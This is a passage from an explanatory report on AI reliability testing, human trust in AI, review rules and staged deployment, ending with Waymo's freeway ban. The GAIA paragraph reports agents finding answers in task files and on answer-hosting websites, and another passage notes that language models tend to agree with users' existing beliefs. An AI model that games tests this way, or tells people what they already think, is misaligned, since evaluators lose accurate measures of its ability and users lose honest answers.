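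Whether the improvements in reliability are "small" depends partly on the scale. Even the weakest agent scores 0.69 for reliability, largely because most agents score above 0.9 for robustness, so there isn't much room to improve. Going from the lowest result to the highest removes 76% of the shortfall from a perfect score in accuracy and 58% in reliability, so reliability still lags, but by less than it appears to in the raw scores. The weakest agent also scores 0.80 on consistency of outcomes, better than most of the others, because it fails the same tasks every time.

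Newer models haven't changed the pattern much. The final version of the study added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, and reliability improved slightly on τ-bench, but on GAIA neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessor. Princeton University's *Agent*, a breakdown of GPT-5.5's scores, puts the model's consistency at 0.84 on one benchmark and 0.61 on the other, which shows how much a result can depend on the task. The tests stop at models from mid-2026, so they can't show whether the strongest models since then are more reliable.

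AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper* accepts that a perfectly accurate agent would need no separate test of reliability, since an agent that never fails is consistent by definition. For unsupervised work with high stakes, it puts the point at which reliability stops being an issue at between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy. The researchers doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach that level. They concede that reliability could still improve quickly, even though it is improving more slowly than accuracy. A straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in three years, but they don't expect progress to follow a straight line.

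### Whether benchmarks measure what they claim to

A benchmark score is reliable only if the answer key and test conditions are sound. An audit of τ-bench found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. On these tasks, every agent's accuracy was higher and calibration was better, because the faulty tasks had made agents look overconfident when they were confident and right.

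Mistakes in a test can also make a system look better than it is. When the researchers audited their GAIA tests, they found that the agents could reach the right answers in a file stored with each task. File names revealed which benchmark it was, and many agents went straight to websites that hosted the answers. The team fixed these problems before running the final tests. It also corrected its consistency formula, which had given a score of zero to every task with mixed results, whether the agent succeeded in four of five attempts or only two.

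The software around a model can affect its test score as much as the model itself does. Princeton University's *HAL*, a public leaderboard for agents, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, when the team ran it inside different software and corrected some grading errors by hand. The team then declared the benchmark solved. Anyone who relied on the earlier score would have badly underestimated what the model could do, a serious mistake for a developer trying to rule out a dangerous ability.

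Answer keys can be wrong even when experts write the questions. *frontier model benchmarks need maintenance audits and rolling updates*, a blog post by ddxgz, summarises two audits of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. FutureHouse, a research organisation, found published evidence that directly conflicted with the official answers to about 29% of the biology and chemistry questions. A team at Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions, verified 641 as they stood, revised 1,170 and left 689 as uncertain. Seven leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the new version, and 30 to 40 points higher on the revised questions. At the agency, if the answer key were wrong on 5% of files, even a perfect system would score right at the limit.

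Researchers often report results without saying how uncertain they are. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of bias in AI hiring tools and found that 75% of the results came with no estimate of variability. American employers often use a rule of thumb that a hiring process may be unfair if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's. Two tools could both average 85% on this measure, but the one whose results varied more would fall below 80% more often, and the averages alone wouldn't show the difference.

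Wilson and colleagues recommend giving a range of probabilities when a single figure would be too exact, and rating the knowledge behind the range as strong, moderate or weak. If the agency's managers considered any weight from zero to one-tenth reasonable for each outside source, they would report a confidence of roughly 70% to 96% and rate the knowledge behind it as weak.

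## What people assume about an AI system before testing it

Few people who work with an AI system see a figure like the agency's 70% to 96%. A clerk who opens the document reader already has a rough idea of how good it is from the news, older software or the chatbot on their phone, and that idea affects which answers they check. In experiments, experience corrects these assumptions slowly, and people also extend them to tasks where they don't hold.

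### One assistant, three tasks

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 American adults did three tasks with what appeared to be a single AI assistant: finding grammar mistakes, planning a day of travel and answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Participants did ten rounds of each task, with the tasks in random order. In each round they either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next one right.

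Before people received any feedback on a task, these estimates depended partly on how much they trusted automation in general. Each extra point on a five-point scale of that trust was associated with an estimate about 8 points higher (out of 100).

Participants' starting estimates also depended on the previous task. Those whose estimates were 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next one 3 to 4 points higher. Some of that link may exist only because optimists give high estimates every time. When the researchers compared each participant's estimates only with that person's own, the link almost vanished, though this is a weak test with two data points per person. There is better evidence in the effect of the AI's accuracy. Participants started about 5 points higher if the AI had been 60 points more accurate on the previous task, and temperament can't explain that because the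 tasks came in random order.

A system's record on one task is at least weak evidence of its general quality, so Biswas and colleagues seem too strict in counting any carry-over between unrelated tasks as a departure from rationality. An allowance of 5 points out of 60 for that evidence is modest, though a much larger one would be hard to defend. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

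Within each task, people learned at about half the rate that Bayes' rule prescribes. The researchers calculated the correct update for each participant by asking in advance how a right or wrong answer would change their estimate. Suppose someone estimates the AI's accuracy at 60% and is about as confident as if they had seen it get six out of ten answers right. If it then gets three of the next ten right, the estimate should fall to 9/20, or 45%. At half the Bayesian rate, it would fall only to about 52%.

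The odds that a participant would hand the next question to the AI rose by about a fifth when their estimate of the AI was 10 points higher, and fell by about a seventh when their confidence in their own ability was 10 points higher.

Using a scripted AI simplifies the arithmetic but limits what the experiment can show about real systems. The assistant's accuracy never varied with the wording of a request, and participants could only accept or refuse its help, whereas users of a real chatbot can question it and edit what it writes. Grammar was always the task it did badly, so the effects of task and accuracy are hard to separate. Most importantly, participants saw the right answer after every round. A clerk who accepts a wrong answer about a claim may not find out for a year, if ever, so clerks could easily learn more slowly than these participants.

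### Trusting a better model with the wrong questions

Someone who has seen a chatbot answer one question has to guess how it would do on another. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the pattern behind such guesses the human generalization function. It takes one question, the model's answer to it, and a second question, and returns the person's belief that the model would get the second question right.

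To estimate this function, they asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and asked for a revised estimate. They collected 18,972 such examples, using questions from 79 tasks. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions changed nobody's estimate because the two questions were unrelated, such as one about a television sitcom and one about arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find pairs likely to change people's estimates, and collected more of those.

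BERT became fairly good at predicting which pairs would change people's beliefs. Given one pair that had changed beliefs and one that had not, it identified which was which 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the model's first answer was right. Wrong answers changed people's beliefs more often than right ones did.

People's guesses about a model's abilities can make a more capable model perform worse in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. A user who tries both might see that the first is good only for arithmetic, but wrongly assume that the second can do all of mathematics. If the user then gives the second model equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it gets a third of them wrong, while the first model, used only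 for arithmetic, makes no mistakes.

Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models by comparing the models' answers with the beliefs that BERT predicted people would hold. GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569, for users who would rely on a model once they were 50% sure of its answer. It had the worst score, 0.379, for users who required 99%, which is the right threshold if misplaced trust does 99 times as much harm as misplaced doubt. Alpaca, a far weaker model, scored 0.392 for those users. That gap is very small, and the users were simulated, each having seen only one earlier answer. The scores are therefore only weak evidence that better models usually do worse in use, though the arithmetic example shows that they can.

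### Judging difficulty by human standards

People misjudge what AI can do partly because they expect tasks to be as hard for AI as they are for people. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) tested ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, on 414 school mathematics problems. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person, but it was no more likely to fail the problems that people found hard. Participants still expected it to do worse on those, and they lost more faith in it after a mistake on an easy problem than after one on a hard problem.

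The same researchers ran a second test with current and expectant parents, who were potential users of Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. They showed the parents mistakes from other people's real conversations with Dewey. The answers were equally useless, but some were stranger than others. If someone asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is a more understandable mistake than advice on baby food. After seeing the stranger mistakes, 39% of parents chose a link to the chatbot over one to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the understandable ones. Most of Dewey's answers are very useful, so the parents put off by the stranger mistakes turned down a good system.

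GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are long out of date, but later work suggests that the mismatch persists in newer models. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted the choices that GPT-4o would make on a user's behalf, and their predictions were closer to what other people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) examined GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model with adjustable reasoning effort. As that effort increased, the correlation between how hard tasks are for people and how hard they are for the model fell from about 0.65 to 0.45. Human difficulty is therefore still a useful guide to where this model will fail, but it becomes less useful as the model reasons for longer.

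How people react to the mismatch is less certain. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool that drew diagrams and made mistakes on either the simplest or the most complex ones. The researchers expected mistakes on simple diagrams to put people off more. But participants would pay an average of 23 cents to use the tool after mistakes on simple diagrams and 25 cents after mistakes on complex ones, a difference that chance could explain. These participants had watched ten attempts with an easily seen pattern of errors, whereas people in the mathematics experiment judged from one result. People may tolerate strange mistakes if they can predict which tasks will cause them.

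### Algorithm aversion and automation bias

Two well-known findings about trust in machines seem to contradict each other. Algorithm aversion is a preference for human judgment over an algorithm that performs better. Automation bias is a tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, even when there is evidence that it is wrong.

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In one of the paper's five studies, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers and forecast how well real applicants later did. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data. Some participants first saw the results of 15 of the model's forecasts, some saw the results of their own, and others saw both or neither. They then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more applicants. The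 model was more accurate than people in all five studies, but participants who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them.

This may be consistent with the slow learning that Biswas and colleagues measured, because the choice was all or nothing and a small loss of confidence could be enough to reverse it. People may also give machines too little credit for success. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) showed 900 people identical track records and attributed them to an AI, a human forecaster or a random device. A better record raised people's expectations most when they thought it belonged to the human.

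Aversion also looks weaker now than it did in 2015. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 participants and found a small average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation. They argue that it depends heavily on context, is changing quickly and is often a product of how researchers study it. In the usual experiment, for example, people make a forecast themselves and then have to give it up in favour of the algorithm's. Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz (2025), in *Not So Averse After All*, instead gave participants two ready-made forecasts to draw on and found very little aversion.

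Evidence of automation bias mostly comes from people who are already using a system. *The jagged frontier* describes an experiment with 758 consultants in which AI improved the quality and speed of work on tasks within its capabilities. On one task just beyond them, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than those without it. Live Science's *The more that people use AI* reports a 2026 study in which 500 people attempted logic problems from a law school admission test, half of them with ChatGPT. According to Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, most of those with ChatGPT typed one prompt and trusted the answer. They overestimated how well they had done, and the users who knew most about AI were the most overconfident.

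Even users who have caught a chatbot inventing facts often trust it as much as before. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said such experiences had left their trust unchanged, and 31% reported a significant loss.

Whether people prefer AI or a person depends partly on what they think of the system and the task. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) reviews more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. According to MIT Sloan's summary, people prefer AI when they think that it is more capable than a human and that the task doesn't call for personal treatment, as with forecasting a product's sales. If either condition is missing, they prefer a person.

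But people who would rather not use a system can still accept its answers without checking them, as a clerk who dislikes the document reader might at half past four with 40 files to go. Judging from these experiments, aversion is most likely when people are choosing whether to use a system, have an answer of their own to defend and can see the system's mistakes. Automation bias is most likely when the system is already in place, its answer comes first and checking takes effort. Language models' answers are even harder to check because, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out, they can be partly correct and tend to agree with what the user already believes.

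*An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2025) warns that officials who use algorithms may face serious public resistance. At a benefits agency, claimants could easily object to a machine reading their files while the clerks who are supposed to supervise it approve nearly everything it produces.

### What the usual remedies achieve

The obvious remedy is to tell people how accurate the system is. In the diagram experiment, participants saw the tool make one, three or five mistakes in ten attempts, and then a summary of the results. They bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. If they took the summary at face value, using the tool was worth 45 cents to those who had seen one mistake and 25 cents to those who had seen five. The average bids were 27 and 21 cents. The bids moved in the right direction, but by only 6 cents out of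 20, and the people who had seen the best version of the tool undervalued it most. (Participants had to write the instructions for the tool themselves, so some may have bid low because they doubted their own ability to do so.)

Explanations help in some conditions. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), people solved mazes with an AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations made them less likely to accept its wrong answers on hard mazes but made no difference on easy or medium ones. A plausible reason is that an explanation is useful only if checking it is much less work than solving the problem. Kotzian and colleagues found that explanations made people slightly more willing to use a forecast, which is an improvement only if the forecast is good. The effect was about the same whether the forecast came from an algorithm or a person.

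Another common proposal is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. The evidence for this is indirect. Kotzian and colleagues attribute much of the aversion in earlier experiments to participants' attachment to their own forecasts. If they are right, requiring people to answer first should make them less likely to copy the system's mistakes but more likely to reject its good answers. Answering first also uses up most of the time the system was supposed to save.

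Changing how the AI was presented had the largest effect. Dreyfuss and Raux had participants delegate 60 mathematics problems to either a human or an AI, with feedback each time. The AI solved 66% of both easy and hard problems, while humans solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to give the AI only the hard ones. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants ended up using it for everything. When it was presented as a plain "black box", only 15% did, and the share who chose the best policy rose from 55% to 73%. With fewer than 60 people in each group, the true effect could be much smaller. Still, the change is easy to make, and most companies do the opposite when they design their chatbots.

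Asking a system how sure it is can mislead, because the system may be overconfident. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that all the models it tested were still overconfident after repeated failures, though some, particularly Claude models, became much less so.

Replacing the guess with a measurement is more promising. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* describes a method, published in *Nature* in April 2026, that profiles a model's strengths and weaknesses to predict whether it will succeed at tasks it has never attempted. The agency could use such a profile to decide which files to send to a clerk. Showing the profile to the clerks and leaving the decision to them would help less, because the summary of errors had little effect on the bids in the diagram experiment.

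### When a rule relies on human review

Many rules treat a human reviewer as the safeguard against a system's mistakes. A little algebra shows how good the reviewer has to be. Suppose the system errs on a fraction *e* of files. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors, and wrongly overturns a share *w* of its correct answers. The error rate after review is then:

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

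This is lower than *e* only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*w*. Automation bias reduces *c*, and algorithm aversion increases *w*, so either can make review useless. For a reviewer who corrects half of the system's errors, the limits are:

| System's error rate | Share of correct answers the reviewer can overturn before review does more harm than good |
|---|---|
| 12% | 6.8% |
| 5% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 0.5% |

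The better an AI system is, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on its work. A reviewer who helps with a poor system could make a good system's results worse, and would probably be slow to notice if the system changed.

Review can be worthwhile even if it doesn't lower the overall error rate. Wrongly demanding repayment may be worse than missing an overpayment, so a clerk who cancels doubtful demands may spare claimants a lot of harm, even if some overpayments are missed. Review also gives claimants someone to argue with. These are reasons to give the reviewer a particular job, such as checking every demand before it goes out, but not to assume that a person will generally catch the machine's errors. In Michigan, for instance, staff had a part in thousands of fraud findings that turned out to be wrong.

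People may also trust a system with one task because it did well on another. A clerk who has watched the document reader copy income figures perfectly for a month may also trust its answer on whether two claimants live together as a couple, which is a very different question. The clerk may also spend most of the available time on files that look difficult to a person, while the system makes its mistakes on ones that look easy.

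The OPM's advice on hiring tools can excuse a system from testing because an official reviews its output. Such a rule assumes that *c* and *w* are acceptable without measuring them. An agency can measure both before deployment by giving its reviewers the system's output on files for which the agency already knows the correct answers. At an error rate of 5%, it would need about 1,000 files to include 50 of the system's errors. Adding errors deliberately would shorten the test, but reviewers who see a mistake in every third file will soon become more alert than they would be in their normal work, which will make *c* look better than it is.

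## How trust should change once a system is in use

Even after testing the document reader and the clerks who review its output, the benefits agency can't be sure how they will do on next month's files. But it can start by giving the system a small share of the work, then increase that share if the results are good. This is called staged deployment, and most organisations do some informal version of it. The hard part is deciding how much trust to add after a good month and how much to remove after a failure, a software update or a move to a new setting.

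### Stages, and the rules between them

A staged deployment needs a limit on use, a measure of how well the system is doing, and rules for when to expand and when to stop. The agency might start with 50 files a week, while clerks read the same files and make every decision. It would count the files the system got wrong, and write down in advance how good a record would raise the limit to 500 files a week and how bad a record would end the trial. As with a prior, setting these rules first stops people from adjusting them to fit the results.

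A pass mark set in advance can still be too easy to meet. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) gives the example of an aircraft that uses machine learning to taxi itself. A safeguard is supposed to disconnect the machine-learning component when that component goes wrong. The safeguard passes if it fails no more than twice over at least ten taxiing operations, but one that failed 30% of the time would have a 38% chance of passing a ten-operation trial.

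California approves driverless cars in stages. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment. According to the California State Assembly, 36 companies had a permit for testing with a driver and only six for testing without one, while Cruise had lost its permits for driverless testing and deployment. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) also set rules for pilot programs that carry passengers for free before it set rules for paid rides, according to its letter approving a Waymo request (CPUC, 2026).

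### Confidence bootstrapping

Approval before use is sometimes badly wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, give the Boeing 737 MAX as an example. Strigini (2025) shows how much a small doubt about certification matters. Suppose that 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most a one in 10 million chance of an accident per flight, but the other 10% have a one in 100 chance. Someone who boards a new model, knowing nothing else about it, then faces a risk of about one in 1,000. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the model was wrongly certified, and each flight without an accident makes that possibility less likely.

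Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, turn this idea into a rule for expanding use. They ask how much more a vehicle can operate before the chance of an accident becomes unacceptable, and they call that amount the confidence horizon. This avoids having to show that the vehicle has a tiny accident rate over its whole life, which would take hundreds of millions of miles. As the vehicle operates safely, the horizon extends, which allows it to operate more.

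The assessor has to supply one number, the probability that the system has no dangerous faults at all. If it does have faults, the method assumes the most awkward failure rate possible, low enough for the system to have plausibly survived so far but high enough to cause trouble soon. The horizon is then a fixed multiple of the past accident-free operation. For 95% confidence that no accident will happen within it, the assessor needs:

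| Horizon, as a multiple of past operation | Prior probability of no dangerous faults |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 100 | 95% |

In the last row, someone who wants far more assurance than the record provides is relying almost entirely on their initial beliefs. The record contributes more in the other rows.

A growing fleet uses up its horizon faster. In one example, five vehicles run in a restricted site, such as a mine, for two years without an accident. That is 120 vehicle-months, and if a record supports five times as much future operation, it supports another 600. Those 600 would last five vehicles ten years, but only about ten months if the operator starts adding ten vehicles a month. If it adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the horizon never falls below 15 months. An operator can therefore set its growth rate by how much warning it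 wants.

The method suits simple machines in controlled places better than AI systems, which are rarely simple enough to justify assuming a 92% chance that they have no dangerous faults. Bishop and colleagues offer an approximation for road vehicles, for an assessor who is 80% sure that the accident rate is no higher than one in 100 million kilometres. If the required confidence is 90%, the multiple is three, so one test car that runs safely for a month justifies three cars the next month and nine the month after. But the approximation holds only for roughly the first 100 vehicle-months, and only if future conditions match past ones. One test car can't sample every region where the fleet will later drive, and a safe record in summer is weak evidence of safety in winter.

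A single accident also reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero. That is reasonable for a car that crashes in its first 100,000 kilometres when the target is one crash in 100 million. The same rule would be useless for the document reader, which will certainly make some errors in its first few hundred files. The agency needs a rule that allows some errors but still stops a bad system early.

### Checking too often

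If the agency recalculates the 95% upper bound after every file and expands as soon as it falls to 5%, it will expand after 59 files with no errors, 93 with one, 124 with two, 153 with three, and so on. A system with a true error rate of 5% then has about a 13% chance of passing at some point in the first 208 files, because if it fails at 59 files it gets another chance at 93, and another at 124. That chance keeps rising as long as the managers keep checking. If the agency instead chose one of those points in advance and checked only then, the chance would be at most 5%.

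If the managers looked only once, after a fixed number of files, a terrible system would stay in use until the end of the trial. A sequential test lets them look after every file without raising the risk. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the best-known test of this kind in the 1940s.

Suppose the agency wants to distinguish a system with a 1% error rate from one at the 5% limit. It keeps a score that starts at 1, multiplying it by 0.99/0.95 (about 1.042) after each correct answer and by 0.01/0.05 (one-fifth) after each error. The score measures how many times as likely the results so far would be with a 1% error rate as with a 5% rate. The agency expands the system's use if the score reaches 20 and withdraws the system if it falls to 1/20.

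A system that makes no errors reaches 20 after 73 files, and one that makes a single error needs 113. The agency withdraws a system that makes two errors in its first seven files or three in its first 47.

The protection works because the score doesn't grow on average for a system with a 5% error rate. The average multiplier is 0.95 × (0.99/0.95) + 0.05 × (0.01/0.05), which is exactly 1. A positive quantity that starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often anyone looks. This protection requires 73 clean files instead of 59.

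This version of the test is hard on systems in between. One with a 3% error rate meets the agency's limit, but its score tends to drift down, and the agency would withdraw it more often than not. If the managers would be happy with 3%, they should compare 3% with 5%, which takes 144 clean files. (A manager who fixed a prior before the trial and uses Bayes' rule doesn't need this correction, because her result depends on the answers and not on when she looked at them.)

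### What one failure should cost

Suppose a driverless car with a long clean record kills someone. The company finds no fault in the design, calls the death bad luck and asks to keep testing. Zhao and colleagues calculate how many more clean miles the company would need to make the same safety claim it could make before the death.

The penalty can grow with the length of the clean record, because a longer record supports a stronger claim, which can take more driving to restore. For extremely long records, the penalty levels off at one divided by the target death rate. If the target is one-hundredth of human drivers' rate, that is about 9.2 billion miles. In practice, most companies won't be able to restore the claim by driving alone and will have to find other evidence or claim less.

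The calculation also assumes that the log contains enough detail about the failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a monitor that decides whether to intervene in a car's driving. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a real danger. This distinction makes no difference to the assessment as long as the monitor never fails, but it makes a very large difference after one failure.

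In one example, an assessor starts out 90% sure that a monitor fails at most about once in 9 billion decisions. The monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then fails once. If the log records only that a failure occurred, about 10 billion further correct decisions restore the assessor's confidence. If the log records the type of failure, it takes about 10 trillion. If the assessor also can't rule out that a good monitor would never make that type of mistake, no number of correct decisions will restore that confidence.

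A more detailed failure log can make it harder for a system to regain trust. Suppose a monitor misses a danger. If a good monitor's rare failures are nearly all false alarms, the miss is very strong evidence that this monitor isn't a good one. An assessor who knows only that something failed can't draw that conclusion, since the failure might have been a false alarm. Calculating without the failure types therefore leaves out the worst case, even though it looks cautious. Salako and Muhammad recommend that an assessor who doesn't know the types calculate the result for every possible combination and use the lowest.

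These are worst-case results with illustrative numbers, and they assume that someone can label each failure correctly. That is difficult for a monitor that brakes, because a safe outcome after braking doesn't show whether braking was necessary. But it takes little effort to log wrongful demands separately from missed overpayments, and the agency should do so from the first day because it may be impossible to tell them apart later.

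### What carries over to a new version or a new city

All of this assumes that the system stays the same, but the company usually changes the software after a failure. The record from before the change is still good evidence, but counting it in full would assume that the change did no harm. Bishop and colleagues warn that repairs to machine-learning systems don't reliably lower the failure rate and may just make it fluctuate.

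Zhao and colleagues let the assessor state how sure they are that the new version is no worse than the old one. The old version is the car from their earlier example, whose 69 million death-free miles gave an optimistic assessor 95% confidence that it was at least as safe as a human driver. To say the same of the new version, the assessor needs:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further clean miles needed |
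|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

A doubt of one percentage point adds 19 million miles to the distance required. The last row looks absurd because the old version needed only 69 million miles in total. An assessor might well ask why they shouldn't discard the old record and start again.

The 69 million miles came with a strong starting belief, only part of which carries over to the new version. The assessor started out 90% sure that the old version met the goal of being 100 times safer than a human driver, and is 80% sure that the new one is no worse. In the worst case, the probability that both are true is only 70%. A car with no record and a 70% starting belief would need about 194 million clean miles, so the old record saves some driving. It can't save more because, in the remaining 20%, the old version could have been almost perfect while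 the new one falls just short of human safety. The old version would be expected to have a clean record in that case too, so only miles driven by the new version are evidence against that possibility.

For the same reason, a longer record for the old version eventually weakens the case for the new one. Once the old version has driven far enough, the worst-case explanation of its record is that it was extraordinarily good, and knowing that the new version is *probably* no worse is then less reassuring.

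An assessor who has separate reasons to expect the system to perform well in its new setting can make more use of its earlier record. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car that moves from winter to summer driving in one city. The assessor is 80% sure that the car meets its goal in each season, and 90% sure that it performs no worse in summer, because difficult situations make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. With these beliefs, 1,000 failure-free winter trials replace about 120 summer ones. The benefit of adding winter trials levels off, so even a very large number can't fully replace summer testing.

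The same reasoning applies to a move between cities, or from city streets to freeways, but the assessor first has to justify assuming that the new setting is no worse. Weather records can support that claim for summer, but Waymo's own managers gave reasons to doubt it for freeways.

### Waymo's record on city streets

Waymo publishes the longest record of any driverless car company. It reports that over 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone than average human drivers would have had in the same cities, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. The reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco.

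Waymo produced those figures, so its methods are worth checking. The crashes come from federally required reports, and anyone can download the list. Waymo raised the injury crash rate for human drivers to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be roughly 74% instead of 82%. Waymo also adjusted the human rate to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which is reasonable but harder for an outsider to check.

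The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) used a different method in its study of 50 million Waymo miles, mentioned earlier. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police (*Rise of the machines*, 2026). They counted 22% as definitely or possibly reportable. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. That is almost the same as Waymo's own figure, though the IIHS data stop at the end of 2024.

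The cities differed more when all reportable crashes were counted. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where it had driven little. The IIHS study's judgments are independent, but its mileage data came from Waymo. Other companies don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Teoh and colleagues also say that reading every description by hand can't continue as the number of incidents grows. A regulator that wants to expand driverless services in stages would need a better measure.

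The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets than human drivers do is very strong. But it comes from successive software versions and covers only the roads that were compared, and Waymo and IIHS both left freeways out of the human benchmark.

### The freeway closures

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, starting with selected riders in Los Angeles, as FOX 11 reported, and then admitting more. The company said it was building on millions of miles driven on city streets. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* quotes its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, as saying that on freeways "the edge cases are different". One of Waymo's engineering directors added that collisions are more severe at high speed, and that construction and police activity can also differ on freeways.

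Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 to improve how its cars respond in construction zones, soon after a separate recall over cars that had become stuck on flooded roads (ABC7 News, *Waymo pauses freeway rides to improve response in construction zones*). It recalled 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to the freeways in July (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026). The June recall report described more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed freeway work zones (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026).

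On 5 November, three Waymos drove into a closed work zone on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from California freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo also paused driverless freeway rides everywhere else (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The company said the work-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

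Waymo's good average injury rate was unlikely to reveal this problem. Suppose that one mile in 10,000 runs through a closed work zone, and that the cars injured people there at 100 times the average human rate. (Both figures are invented.) Waymo's overall rate would rise from 0.67 injury crashes per million miles to about 0.71, and the reduction compared with human drivers would fall from 82% to 81%. A car that enters a closure and hits nobody doesn't affect the injury figures. *Data* notes that federal records showed no Waymo incidents related to freeway construction in Phoenix, even though the company had paused freeway service there because of construction.

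The staged rollout didn't help much either, because Waymo limited the number of riders but not the situations the cars could meet. With few riders, the cars encounter few closures, so a first stage without incidents is weak evidence that the cars can handle closures. For a rare situation, the operator has to count encounters instead of miles, and may have to create those encounters on a test track.

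One can fairly object to the ban because nobody was hurt, people drive into work zones too, and some passengers who can't take a Waymo on the freeway will travel with a human driver instead. In WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, still considers driverless cars safer than human drivers but says they often can't understand context. In the same article, Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, welcomed regulators acting more firmly than they had before.

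The DMV has the better case, mainly because the failures came back after a recall and a restart. Beyond the cars' original problem with closures, the repeat incursions show that the company misjudged its own repair, which should lower anyone's confidence that the next version will be better. The ban also covered only the roads where the evidence was bad and left the city service running, where the evidence is good. That is more precise than trusting or distrusting Waymo as a whole, and similar in spirit to the duty of US federal agencies to stop using a high-impact system that they can't make safe enough.

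The rule for starting again is much vaguer. Kelety reports that the restrictions will last until Waymo shows it has taken "effective corrective actions", and the announcement gives no number. Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without a mistake to be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that its cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000. These encounters would have to involve different closures, because when three cars running the same software meet the same work zone, the outcome is closer to one result than to three. Waymo has kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so it can collect some of those encounters while a person is there to brake.

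## One case under legal rules and under measurement

The benefits agency still has its three test results: no errors in 60 of its own files, a 12% error rate in an outside study of another agency's files, and a 3% error rate in the vendor's test. A lawyer and a statistician could draw opposite conclusions from these results, mostly because each would be answering a different question. It also matters whether the agency wants to use the system's output against someone or only to start using the system.

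### Prosecuting a claimant

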